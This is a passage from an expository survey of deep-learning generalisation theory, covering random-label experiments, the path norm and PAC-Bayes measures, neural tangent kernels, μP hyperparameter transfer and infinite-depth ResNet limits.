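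Their own answer starts from Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting a sequence of bits that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all possible computer programs, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. If a program assigns probability $\nu(x)$ to a sequence $x$, the average assigns it at least $2^{-\ell}\nu(x)$. Taking logarithms, the average loses to that program by at most about $\ell$ bits in total, however long the sequence is. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened.)

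To deal with the choice of language, Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs look up everything the predictor already has access to, such as installed software and downloaded text, which they call the predictor's information vantage point. They then prove that, up to a constant, a rival can beat this version by no more than the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. A further theorem shows that no short procedure can be expected to produce much of that information from scratch. These results give a reason to use the method without assuming that the world is simple. They guarantee that no rival available to the predictor would have done much better, though the predictions may still be inaccurate.

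Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because computing the average would require knowing which programs will never produce another bit, and Turing's halting problem makes that impossible in general. No computable predictor has the same guarantee, because another computable predictor can always confidently forecast the opposite and outperform it by an unlimited amount. The guarantee also fails for the number of errors. Solomonoff induction gets every bit wrong on some sequences, even though one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half of them right.

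Solomonoff induction is more a standard of comparison for neural networks than an explanation of them. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks favour simple functions, but they leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general and how practical optimisers affect it. Solomonoff induction has no layers or learning rate, so by itself it can't explain why SGD trained a 34-layer residual network better than a plain one.

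### One algorithm on one distribution

The theorems do not rule out bounds for a specific algorithm on a specific kind of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists look for these. They suggest that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models either name the distributions on which it is tight or state an assumption about the algorithm that avoids the trade-off.

The linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter contains a bound of this type. Uniform convergence can't show that the classifier generalises, but a direct calculation can, because the signal contributes 4 to the output and the noise contributes about 0.32. The calculation needs exact formulas for the distribution and for the weights after training. Theorists have neither for a ResNet trained on photographs. Even for the two spheres, where Nagarajan and Kolter chose the distribution and the network had only one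 hidden layer, they found the learning process too difficult to analyse precisely, so they had to train the network and measure what it did.

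## Experiments that change the data, the network or the optimiser one at a time

Researchers can train a network and measure the result even when nobody can derive how it will behave. The most informative experiments change either the data, the architecture or the optimiser and keep everything else fixed.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label but kept the images, the networks, SGD and its settings the same. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were fully connected, so every unit received every output of the previous layer.

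| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

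These results come from training without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels teach a network nothing that helps on the test set, so test accuracy was bound to be about 10%. Surprisingly, the networks still fitted the randomly labelled training set almost perfectly, and took only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes.

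The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, optimiser and number of examples were identical in the two runs, so any upper bound on the gap that depends only on these must be the same for both. A correct bound must therefore be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels.

This argument applies to the VC dimension, and also to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions $\mathcal H$ can match random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

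$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big]$$

If some function in the class matches almost any labelling, this quantity is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is vacuous. Uniform stability is the most that replacing one training example can ever change the result. It is a property of the algorithm rather than the class, but it doesn't depend on the actual labels either, so it can't distinguish the two runs.

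Theorists already knew that large networks can represent functions that memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues constructed a simple two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. However, SGD doesn't find every function a network can represent, as the plain 34-layer network showed, so ordinary training might have been confined to a simple class of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains that the experiment rules this out, because a simple class would have led to a high training error on random labels.

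Explicit regularisation helps, but it doesn't make the older explanations work. Removing weight decay and random image cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Even with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), the larger Inception network fitted 91% of the random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay.

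The result is compatible with explanations that involve the data, such as Wilson's soft preference for simple functions. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorised the rest.

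*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained convolutional networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then continued training them on fresh images. Training on random labels sometimes helped the later training, because the networks had learned properties of the images while memorising the labels, and sometimes hurt it, because the later layers had become too specialised.

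### The same images, different architectures

The random-label experiment rules out explanations based on the architecture alone, but the architecture still matters. All four networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies ranged from 51% to 86%. The number of weights doesn't explain the order, since the largest network came third. The Inception network also had a higher initial learning rate than the others, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the 35-point difference.

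Zhang and Louis (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Position*. (This is Shuofeng Zhang, not the Zhang of the random-label experiment.) They trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on MNIST digits, then rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same random way and trained again. The rearrangement destroys no information, because it is reversible.

The fully connected network had a test error of about 3% before and after the pixels were rearranged. Its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so rearranging them amounts to renaming its inputs. The ResNet's filters combine neighbouring pixels, and its error rose from 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%, depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule. The ResNet was therefore better than the fully connected network on ordinary digits but worse on rearranged ones. This reversal is a clear small example of test error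 depending jointly on architecture and data, since no score for an architecture alone could predict it.

### Path norm

Since the architecture and the optimiser's settings aren't enough to predict the gap, theorists turned to numbers that they could compute from the trained weights. One of the best regarded is the path norm. To compute it, square every weight, set every input to 1, run the network, add up the outputs and take the square root. This amounts to

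$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{w\,\in\,\text{path}} w^2}$$

where a path runs from one input to one output. (Zhang and Louis also divide the sum by the number of training examples.)

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+2x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;3x_1),\qquad f=2h_1-h_2$$

If we square each weight and set each input to 1, the hidden units equal $1+4=5$ and $9$, and the output is $4\cdot5+1\cdot9=29$. The path norm is the square root of this output, $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4.

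If we multiply the weights into $h_1$ by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10, the function and the path norm stay the same. The sum of the squared weights, a cruder measure, would change a lot. But if we double the weights of the last layer, the path norm doubles, even though $f$ keeps its sign and the classifier gives the same answers. The margin, which is how far $f$ is on the correct side of zero on the training examples, also doubles, so researchers often divide the path norm by it.

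### Ten thousand networks at a time

Researchers had usually tested such measures on a few networks each. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared 40 of them on more than 10,000 networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The remaining networks came from repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They stopped training at the same low loss every time, so that a measure could not predict generalisation just by tracking how well each network fitted its training data.

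A good measure should be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The standard score, Kendall's $\tau$, takes every pair of networks, counts $+1$ if the measure ranks them in the same order as their gaps and $-1$ if it reverses them, and averages. Jiang and colleagues realised that this is too generous, because a measure that detects only depth, and is otherwise random, would score 0.36. They therefore compared only pairs of networks that differed in one setting, and averaged the results over all the other settings and then over the seven types of change. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this stricter test.

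The best measure scored 0.52, which corresponds to the right order about three times in four. It is a form of sharpness, based on how large a change to the weights, relative to their size, would raise the training error to 10%. The path norm scored 0.31. A PAC-Bayes measure scored 0.36; in the version that Zhang and Louis later used, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac np+10}$$

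where $\|w\|$ is the length of the list of all the weights, $\sigma$ is the amount of random noise the weights tolerate before the training error rises too far, and $p$ is the allowed failure probability. A measure from a well-known bound, based on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, scored $-0.43$. It was wrong far more often than right, and in the wrong direction for all seven settings.

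Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's error across changes of setting, because a theory of generalisation should work across the whole range of conditions it claims to cover. A measure that is always right for nine changes of setting and always wrong for the tenth has an average error of only 10%, but the tenth change is still a counterexample to it as a theory.

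They trained 10,000 convolutional networks, with ten seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. For each pair of combinations that differed in only one setting, they compared all ten runs of one with all ten of the other and counted how often each measure ranked two runs in the wrong order. They discarded comparisons in which the gaps were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width. They then scored each measure by its worst result instead of its average.

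Each of the 24 measures tested gave the wrong order every time for at least one change of setting. Many failed on most changes of depth, which is stronger evidence against them than a single failure among so many changes. But most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on norms were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Many also predicted the size of the generalisation gap better than a constant guess did, so they carry some information. None is close to a general explanation, and Gastpar and colleagues later proved that no bound of this type can be uniformly tight.

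### Changing only the optimiser

Dziugaite and colleagues used SGD throughout, so their results don't cover other optimisers. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. They repeated this with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
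|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts at about $10^5$ | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near $10^{-1}$ | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm differed by a factor of about a million between the two optimisers at the same learning rate, but the test error was nearly the same. Dividing the path norm by the margin did little to correct this mismatch.

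The learning rate can also change the direction of the trend. When Zhang and Louis randomised a growing share of the labels, the test error rose, as expected. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as the share of random labels grew. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Someone who tried only one of these learning rates could have mistaken the trend for a general effect of harder data.

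These are extreme cases. Zhang and Louis also compared networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, on two datasets and three architectures. The path norm of two such networks typically differed by a factor of about 2.9, and the PAC-Bayes measure by about 1.7. Those runs stopped soon after the networks had fitted the training data, whereas the runs in the table had no early stopping, which may explain part of the difference. Some measures varied far more, such as the product of the layers' norms, which typically differed by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Stability isn't enough to make a measure good, since the number of weights didn't vary at all and is a poor guide to generalisation.

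Equal test errors don't imply equal functions. Two networks that both get 10% of images wrong may get different images wrong, so a defender of the path norm can argue that it perhaps reflects a real difference between them. Many researchers think that a good measure *should* respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. To answer these objections, Zhang and Louis needed two training runs that produce exactly the same function.

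### Two schedules that compute the same function

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the previous layer's outputs to a standard spread, so multiplying that layer's weights by 10 does not change the network's output. A network is scale-invariant if multiplying all its weights by any $c>0$ leaves its output unchanged, so that $f(x;c\theta)=f(x;\theta)$. In such a network, the gradient at $c\theta$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $\theta$, because larger weights need a proportionally larger change to have the same effect.

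Without momentum, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Now pick a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1 and consider the weights $\tilde\theta_t=\alpha^{-t}\theta_t$, which get larger relative to $\theta_t$ at every step. Substituting them into the equation, and using the rule for the gradient, gives

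$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1-\eta\lambda}{\alpha}\,\tilde\theta_t-\eta\,\alpha^{-2t-1}\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t)$$

This is still gradient descent, but with a learning rate that grows exponentially and a different weight decay, which stays non-negative as long as $\alpha$ is at least $1-\eta\lambda$. Since $\tilde\theta_t$ is a multiple of $\theta_t$, the two runs compute the same function at every step. Zhang and Louis proved the general version, with momentum, building on earlier work by Li and Arora.

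With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and $\alpha = 0.99995$, the second run's weights are about 148 times larger than the first's after 100,000 steps. Any measure that grows with the size of the weights will then give two very different values for the same function, and at least one of them must poorly describe how well that function generalises.

Zhang and Louis trained a scale-invariant fully connected network on MNIST and varied how fast the learning rate grew. When it grew faster, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. The rise in the PAC-Bayes measures is a little puzzling, because in a fully scale-invariant network the noise $\sigma$ that the weights tolerate should grow in proportion to $\|w\|$, and the two should cancel in the formula. The last layer may be responsible, because Zhang and Louis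 froze it and it is not scale-invariant.

In the case the theorem covers, the functions are the same, so a defender of the path norm can't argue that it reflects a difference between them. The theorem doesn't show that every measure based on weights must fail, since a measure can divide out the scale. It also doesn't cover a switch from SGD to Adam, which can change the function.

### A measure that follows the data but not the optimiser

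The PAC-Bayes measure is steadier than the path norm when the optimiser changes, but Zhang and Louis found that it can fail to reflect how hard a dataset is. They trained ResNet-50 with fixed settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST is by far the easiest of these and CIFAR-10 by far the hardest. The test errors showed this, but the PAC-Bayes measure was almost the same for all three datasets, whether they used Adam or SGD.

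They contrasted it with the bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis had proposed in 2020, which concerns functions instead of weights. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that a network with random weights happens to give the right label to every example in the training set $S$. For two classes, and a function drawn at random from those that fit $S$ (in proportion to how often random weights produce them), the error $L_D$ satisfies

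$$-\ln(1-L_D)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1p+\ln\frac1q}{n-1}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the allowed failure probabilities for the draw of the sample and the draw of the function.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and both failure probabilities are 5%. If one random network in $2^{1000}$ fits the labels, the bound on the error is 6.8%. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to label the examples, so a random labelling has an average probability of one in $2^{10{,}000}$. At that probability, the bound is about 50%, the error rate of guessing. The bound therefore differs between true and random labels, which is impossible for a bound based on the architecture alone.

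In Zhang and Louis's tests, it ranked the three datasets correctly and was close to the true errors, although they had to merge each dataset's classes into two to compute it. It also passed the pixel test. When they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, it stayed at 14.2% for the fully connected network. For the ResNet it rose from 10.1% to 17.0%, and the true error rose too.

Louis helped to invent the bound, so the comparison isn't neutral, but Zhang and Louis acknowledge the bound's limits. Its formula doesn't include the optimiser, so the bound cannot be fragile when the optimiser changes or explain any difference the optimiser makes. They also estimate $P(S)$ with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The approximation leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training, which may be how real networks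 outperform it. They present the bound as a tool for calibrating other measures.

### Why accuracy is steadier than its explanations

In these experiments, the choice of optimiser affected accuracy less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues tested the common belief that SGD gives smaller generalisation gaps than Adam, and Adam smaller ones than the related method RMSProp. After they tuned each method, this ordering scored $-0.06$ on their scale, no better than chance. The belief that deeper networks have smaller gaps scored 0.91. The evidence for joint dependence is thus stronger for data and architecture than for the optimiser, at least among well-tuned optimisers.

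Yet the quantities that theorists hoped would explain this steady accuracy vary a lot. The most natural explanation is that generalisation is a property of the function, and that a huge number of weight settings compute the same function or similar ones, so the optimiser can move the weights a long way without affecting the accuracy. But the functions may also differ in ways that ordinary test error doesn't reveal. The ten small MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained had nearly identical accuracies but very different certified robustness. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) found that many generalisation measures predict performance much better or worse when the test data come from a different distribution, though a smaller group remains fairly stable.

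It is unclear how far these results extend to larger networks. Apart from some of the random-label runs, the experiments all used images at most 32 pixels across, and none involved language. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were smaller than those in commercial use. Dziugaite and colleagues left out residual networks because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to them, so the largest comparisons don't cover the architecture that most needs explaining.

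Controlled experiments also reveal causes less directly here than in other sciences. Changing the learning rate can change both the path norm and the error, but this doesn't show that one drives the other, and researchers usually can't change the path norm alone. The pair of schedules is a rare exception. It changes the size of the weights without changing the function, so in scale-invariant networks their size alone cannot determine the error.

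To look for a mechanism, Zhang and Louis studied linear regression with more coefficients than data points, where many solutions fit the data exactly and the training method determines which one is reached. Suppose training reaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, $(\sum_i|w_i|^p)^{1/p}$, for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2. Zhang and Louis had derived that the $\ell_r$ norm of this solution keeps moving in one direction as the amount of data grows if $r<2(p-1)$, and levels off if $r>2(p-1)$. The $\ell_1$ norm, for example, keeps moving when $p=2$ but levels off when $p=1.25$. Changing which solution the optimiser reaches can therefore change the trend of a norm even in a linear model. They suspect something similar happens to the path norm of a ResNet, but they could prove it only for the linear case.

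## Solvable models and infinite-size limits

Zhang and Louis used linear regression because nobody can solve the equations that describe how a ResNet trains. Theorists often simplify a network until they can calculate exactly how training changes it. A network's output normally depends non-linearly on both its input and its weights. Most exact results come from making one of these dependences linear or letting the network become infinitely large.

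### Deep linear networks

Removing the non-linear functions from a two-layer network leaves a product of matrices, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the second layer doesn't extend what the network can represent. But the loss now depends on products of weights, so it isn't bowl-shaped as it is with a single matrix, and training takes a different path.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this path. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into components (by singular value decomposition), each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with some strength $s$. Let $u$ be the strength of that component in the network, which is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If the two weights start out small and equal, then

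$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so $u$ hardly grows while both are small. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$.

Take two components with strengths 4 and 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting value of 0.001 for each $u$. Solving the equation gives the share of each component that the network has learned:

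| Steps | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 3,500 | over 99% | 52% | 97% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

The last column is for a single matrix that starts at zero, which learns every component at the same relative speed. The two architectures can represent the same functions, and both arrive at the same one with enough training. But after 2,000 steps, the two-layer network has learned almost nothing of the weak component, while the single matrix has learned 86% of it. At that point, the two-layer network will do better on new examples if the weak component is noise in the training sample, and worse if it is a real pattern. So even in a model this simple, the error depends jointly on the architecture, the data and when training stops.

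The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, a small learning rate and initial weights that already line up with the components. Saxe and colleagues found that small random initial weights gave similar curves. They also found similar curves in a network with a non-linear function between its layers, but warned that this result probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that later work found that smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay strengthen the preference for strong components.

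These networks can compute only linear functions of the input, and no linear function can classify photographs well. We can therefore use them to show how depth affects training, but not why a deep network recognises a cat.

### The neural tangent kernel

The opposite simplification keeps the network non-linear in its input but makes it linear in its weights. If the weights stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion is accurate:

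$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\; f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\nabla f$ lists how much the output on $x$ changes with each weight. Suppose the network has one output and the loss is half the average squared error on $n$ examples. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$$

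Multiplying both sides by $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ gives the change in the output on any input $x$:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The changing weights no longer appear, and only $K$ matters. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a correction on one input changes the output on another. If $K$ is large for two photographs of cats, training on the first also improves the answer on the second.

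*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel and proved that the description becomes exact for fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, $K$ stays constant throughout training and depends only on the depth, the non-linear function and the spread of the initial weights, not on the random seed.

The architecture therefore enters through $K$. For a fully connected network, the formula of Jacot and colleagues builds $K$ layer by layer from the dot products $x\cdot x'$, $x\cdot x$ and $x'\cdot x'$. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these unchanged, so the infinitely wide network generalises exactly as well as before, which matches what Zhang and Louis found for a finite network. A convolutional network's kernel compares small patches of the two images, and rearranging the pixels changes those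 patches.

The data enter through the eigenfunctions of $K$. These are functions $\varphi_j$ that averaging against the kernel only rescales:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\varphi_j(x_i)=\lambda_j\,\varphi_j(x)$$

The part of the network's error that lies along $\varphi_j$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_j t}$, so a component with a ten times larger eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. Theorists have used this structure to predict the average test error of linearised networks for arbitrary target functions, and Simon and colleagues report that the predictions are accurate. So for this class of models, there is a working theory of how generalisation depends on architecture and data together.

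An important limitation of the kernel model is that the labels can't make the network more sensitive to whatever turns out to be useful. A component's learning speed depends only on $\lambda_j$, which the architecture and inputs determine before training uses any labels. In the deep linear network, by contrast, the speed depended on $s$, the strength of the component's relationship with the labels.

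### Why the features stay put

The reason is how little each weight has to move in a very wide network. Consider one hidden layer with $n$ units and an output scaled by $1/\sqrt n$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

If every $a_i$ changes by about $1/\sqrt n$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$, which is enough to fit the labels. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01. The weights $w_i$ into the hidden units also move by about this much, so the network's internal representation of each input stays almost the same as at random initialisation.

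If we replace $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ and raise the learning rate to compensate, the weights have to change by about 1 to have the same effect, because $n\cdot\frac1n\cdot1=1$. The hidden units then change substantially, and the network learns features.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training "lazy" when the weights barely move. They showed that almost any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if we multiply the output by a large enough number $\alpha$, because the weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far. Laziness therefore isn't really a consequence of having many weights. Simon and colleagues reproduced one of their demonstrations, in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to match the output of one with three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three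 directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved.

Lazy training is easy to analyse but seems a poor model of practice. When Chizat and colleagues made standard convolutional networks lazy, the networks' accuracy dropped to the level of some classical linear methods. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019) compares published CIFAR-10 accuracies of 96% for a ResNet, 85% for kernels built from random features and 77% for neural tangent kernels. Predictions from the lazy limit therefore usually overestimate how much data a network needs.

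Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every way of setting each layer's output scale, initial weights and learning rate as powers of the width. Some choices make the network blow up, and others leave its function unchanged by training. They proved that every other choice leads to one of the two regimes as the width goes to infinity, either a kernel or feature learning, and never both. The default settings in common software lead to a kernel, once the learning rate is low enough to prevent a blow-up. The theorem covers only infinite width and a fixed number of training steps, so real networks with these settings may still learn features.

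Yang and Hu also identified the maximal update parametrisation (μP), the scaling that lets every layer learn as much as possible without diverging. They tested it on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. With μP, the two groups separated more clearly as the width grew. The infinitely wide network, which they could compute exactly for this task, did better than any of the finite ones.

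### Settings that carry over from small models

The feature-learning limit has had one clear practical benefit, which is to help engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust. Trying many values on the largest models takes too much compute. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses a toy problem to explain why the right scaling helps. Suppose we want the best multiplier $c$ for a sum of $n$ independent random numbers with mean zero. The sum typically grows as $\sqrt n$, so the best $c$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and a value tuned at $n=100$ is ten times too large at $n=10{,}000$. But if we write $c=\alpha/\sqrt n$ and tune $\alpha$, the best $\alpha$ hardly changes once $n$ is large.

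μP does the same for the layers of a network. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for a fully connected network with default scaling shifted by a factor of about ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, while with μP it stayed nearly constant. The researchers then tuned a language model with 13 million weights and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result beat the published figures for BERT-large, and all of the tuning cost about as much as training that model once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they tuned a model with 40 million weights, at 7% of the cost of the main training run, and again beat the published figures.

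This is good evidence that the recipe works, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation assumes a fixed dataset and a number of training steps that stays finite as the width goes to infinity. In real runs, the number of steps is much larger than the network's width, and engineers usually increase the data along with the model. The derivation also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the network, which they don't.

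Kalra and Barkeshli tested which parts of μP matter in practice by training transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard scaling. Nearly all of the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, the table that converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. The standard scaling divided every layer's learning rate by the width. Hidden layers need this because each of their units adds up as many terms as the network is wide, but looking up a table entry involves no such sum. When the embedding layer's learning rate was no longer divided by the width, the standard scaling did about as well as μP, and lowering that rate in μP brought the instabilities back. The theory gave the right value for this layer, but several of its other prescriptions made little difference.

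Other results suggest the theory is incomplete. *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings for transformers carry over to longer training, with some caveats, but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that they need adjusting for longer training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit is greatest early in training and lasts longer only if engineers also change the weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks at all. The first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, which *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits to Hayou, covers only deep linear networks.

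### Two ways to make a ResNet infinitely deep

Each of the $L$ blocks in a ResNet adds a contribution to the signal. To let $L$ go to infinity, theorists have to shrink each contribution, and the limit they get depends on how much they shrink it.

At initialisation the blocks' contributions are random and partly cancel, so a sum of $L$ of them has a typical size of $\sqrt L$. If we multiply each block's output by $1/\sqrt L$, the random parts add up to about 1 at any depth, and the signal performs a random walk through the network. If we multiply by $1/L$ instead, the random parts of 100 blocks add up to only 0.1, and they vanish as the depth grows. Only the blocks' consistent effects remain, and these are mostly learned. The signal then changes smoothly with depth, and an ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes it.

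Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained with the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit is more important. The original ResNets used neither factor. They relied on normalisation layers to control the signal, and most of the theory leaves these layers out.

Earlier theorems about the $1/L$ scaling concerned whether training finds a good solution. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions*, showed that for certain non-linear functions the infinite model reaches the lowest possible loss. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, objected that such results show only that training reaches the best solution if it converges. They proved that it does converge if the loss is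 already small at the start.

### How closely a finite ResNet follows its limit

These results left open how well an infinite model describes a finite residual network (ResNet) of realistic shape. A ResNet has at least three sizes: the number of blocks $L$, the number of hidden units $M$ in each block, and the length $D$ of the vector passed between blocks. Earlier analyses typically fixed $D$ and let $M$ grow, but engineers increase both.

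Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, gave the first proof that the training of feature-learning ResNets converges as all three sizes grow. Their network is

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_{j\ell}\;\rho\big(u_{j\ell}\cdot h_{\ell-1}\big)$$

up to a choice of units, where $h_\ell$ is the signal after block $\ell$, $u$ and $v$ are the weights and $\rho$ is a smooth non-linear function. After a fixed number of training steps, the difference between the finite and the infinite network is, with high probability, at most

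$$c\left(\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

The first term comes from using separate blocks instead of continuous depth, the second from the finite number of hidden units, and the third from the finite length of the signal. With 100 blocks and $D=M=4{,}096$, the terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.016. If the network has the best shape for its size, the bound falls as $P^{-1/6}$, where $P$ is the number of weights, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many weights. Experiments suggest that the network's final output converges a little faster, as $P^{-1/5}$.

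The main weakness is the constant $c$, which grows faster than exponentially with both the number of training steps and the number of examples. Chaintron and colleagues tested their rates by training for 15 steps on ten examples of random numbers, and the predicted pattern fitted very well. For training on the scale of the ImageNet ResNets, the proved bound would be useless. The proof also requires gradients computed on all the examples instead of small batches, and it clips some quantities in the gradient to a fixed range. Chaintron and colleagues expect that a more careful proof could greatly reduce the dependence on the number of examples.

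It didn't take them long. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of examples at all, and they no longer needed the clipping. They also found a much simpler description of the limit. Previous equations for it had to keep track of the whole history of training. The new result is that the infinite network is just another model trained by gradient descent, one in which the signal $h$ follows

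$$\frac{\partial h(s,x)}{\partial s}=\mathbb{E}\big[v(s)\,\rho\big(u(s)\cdot h(s,x)\big)\big]$$

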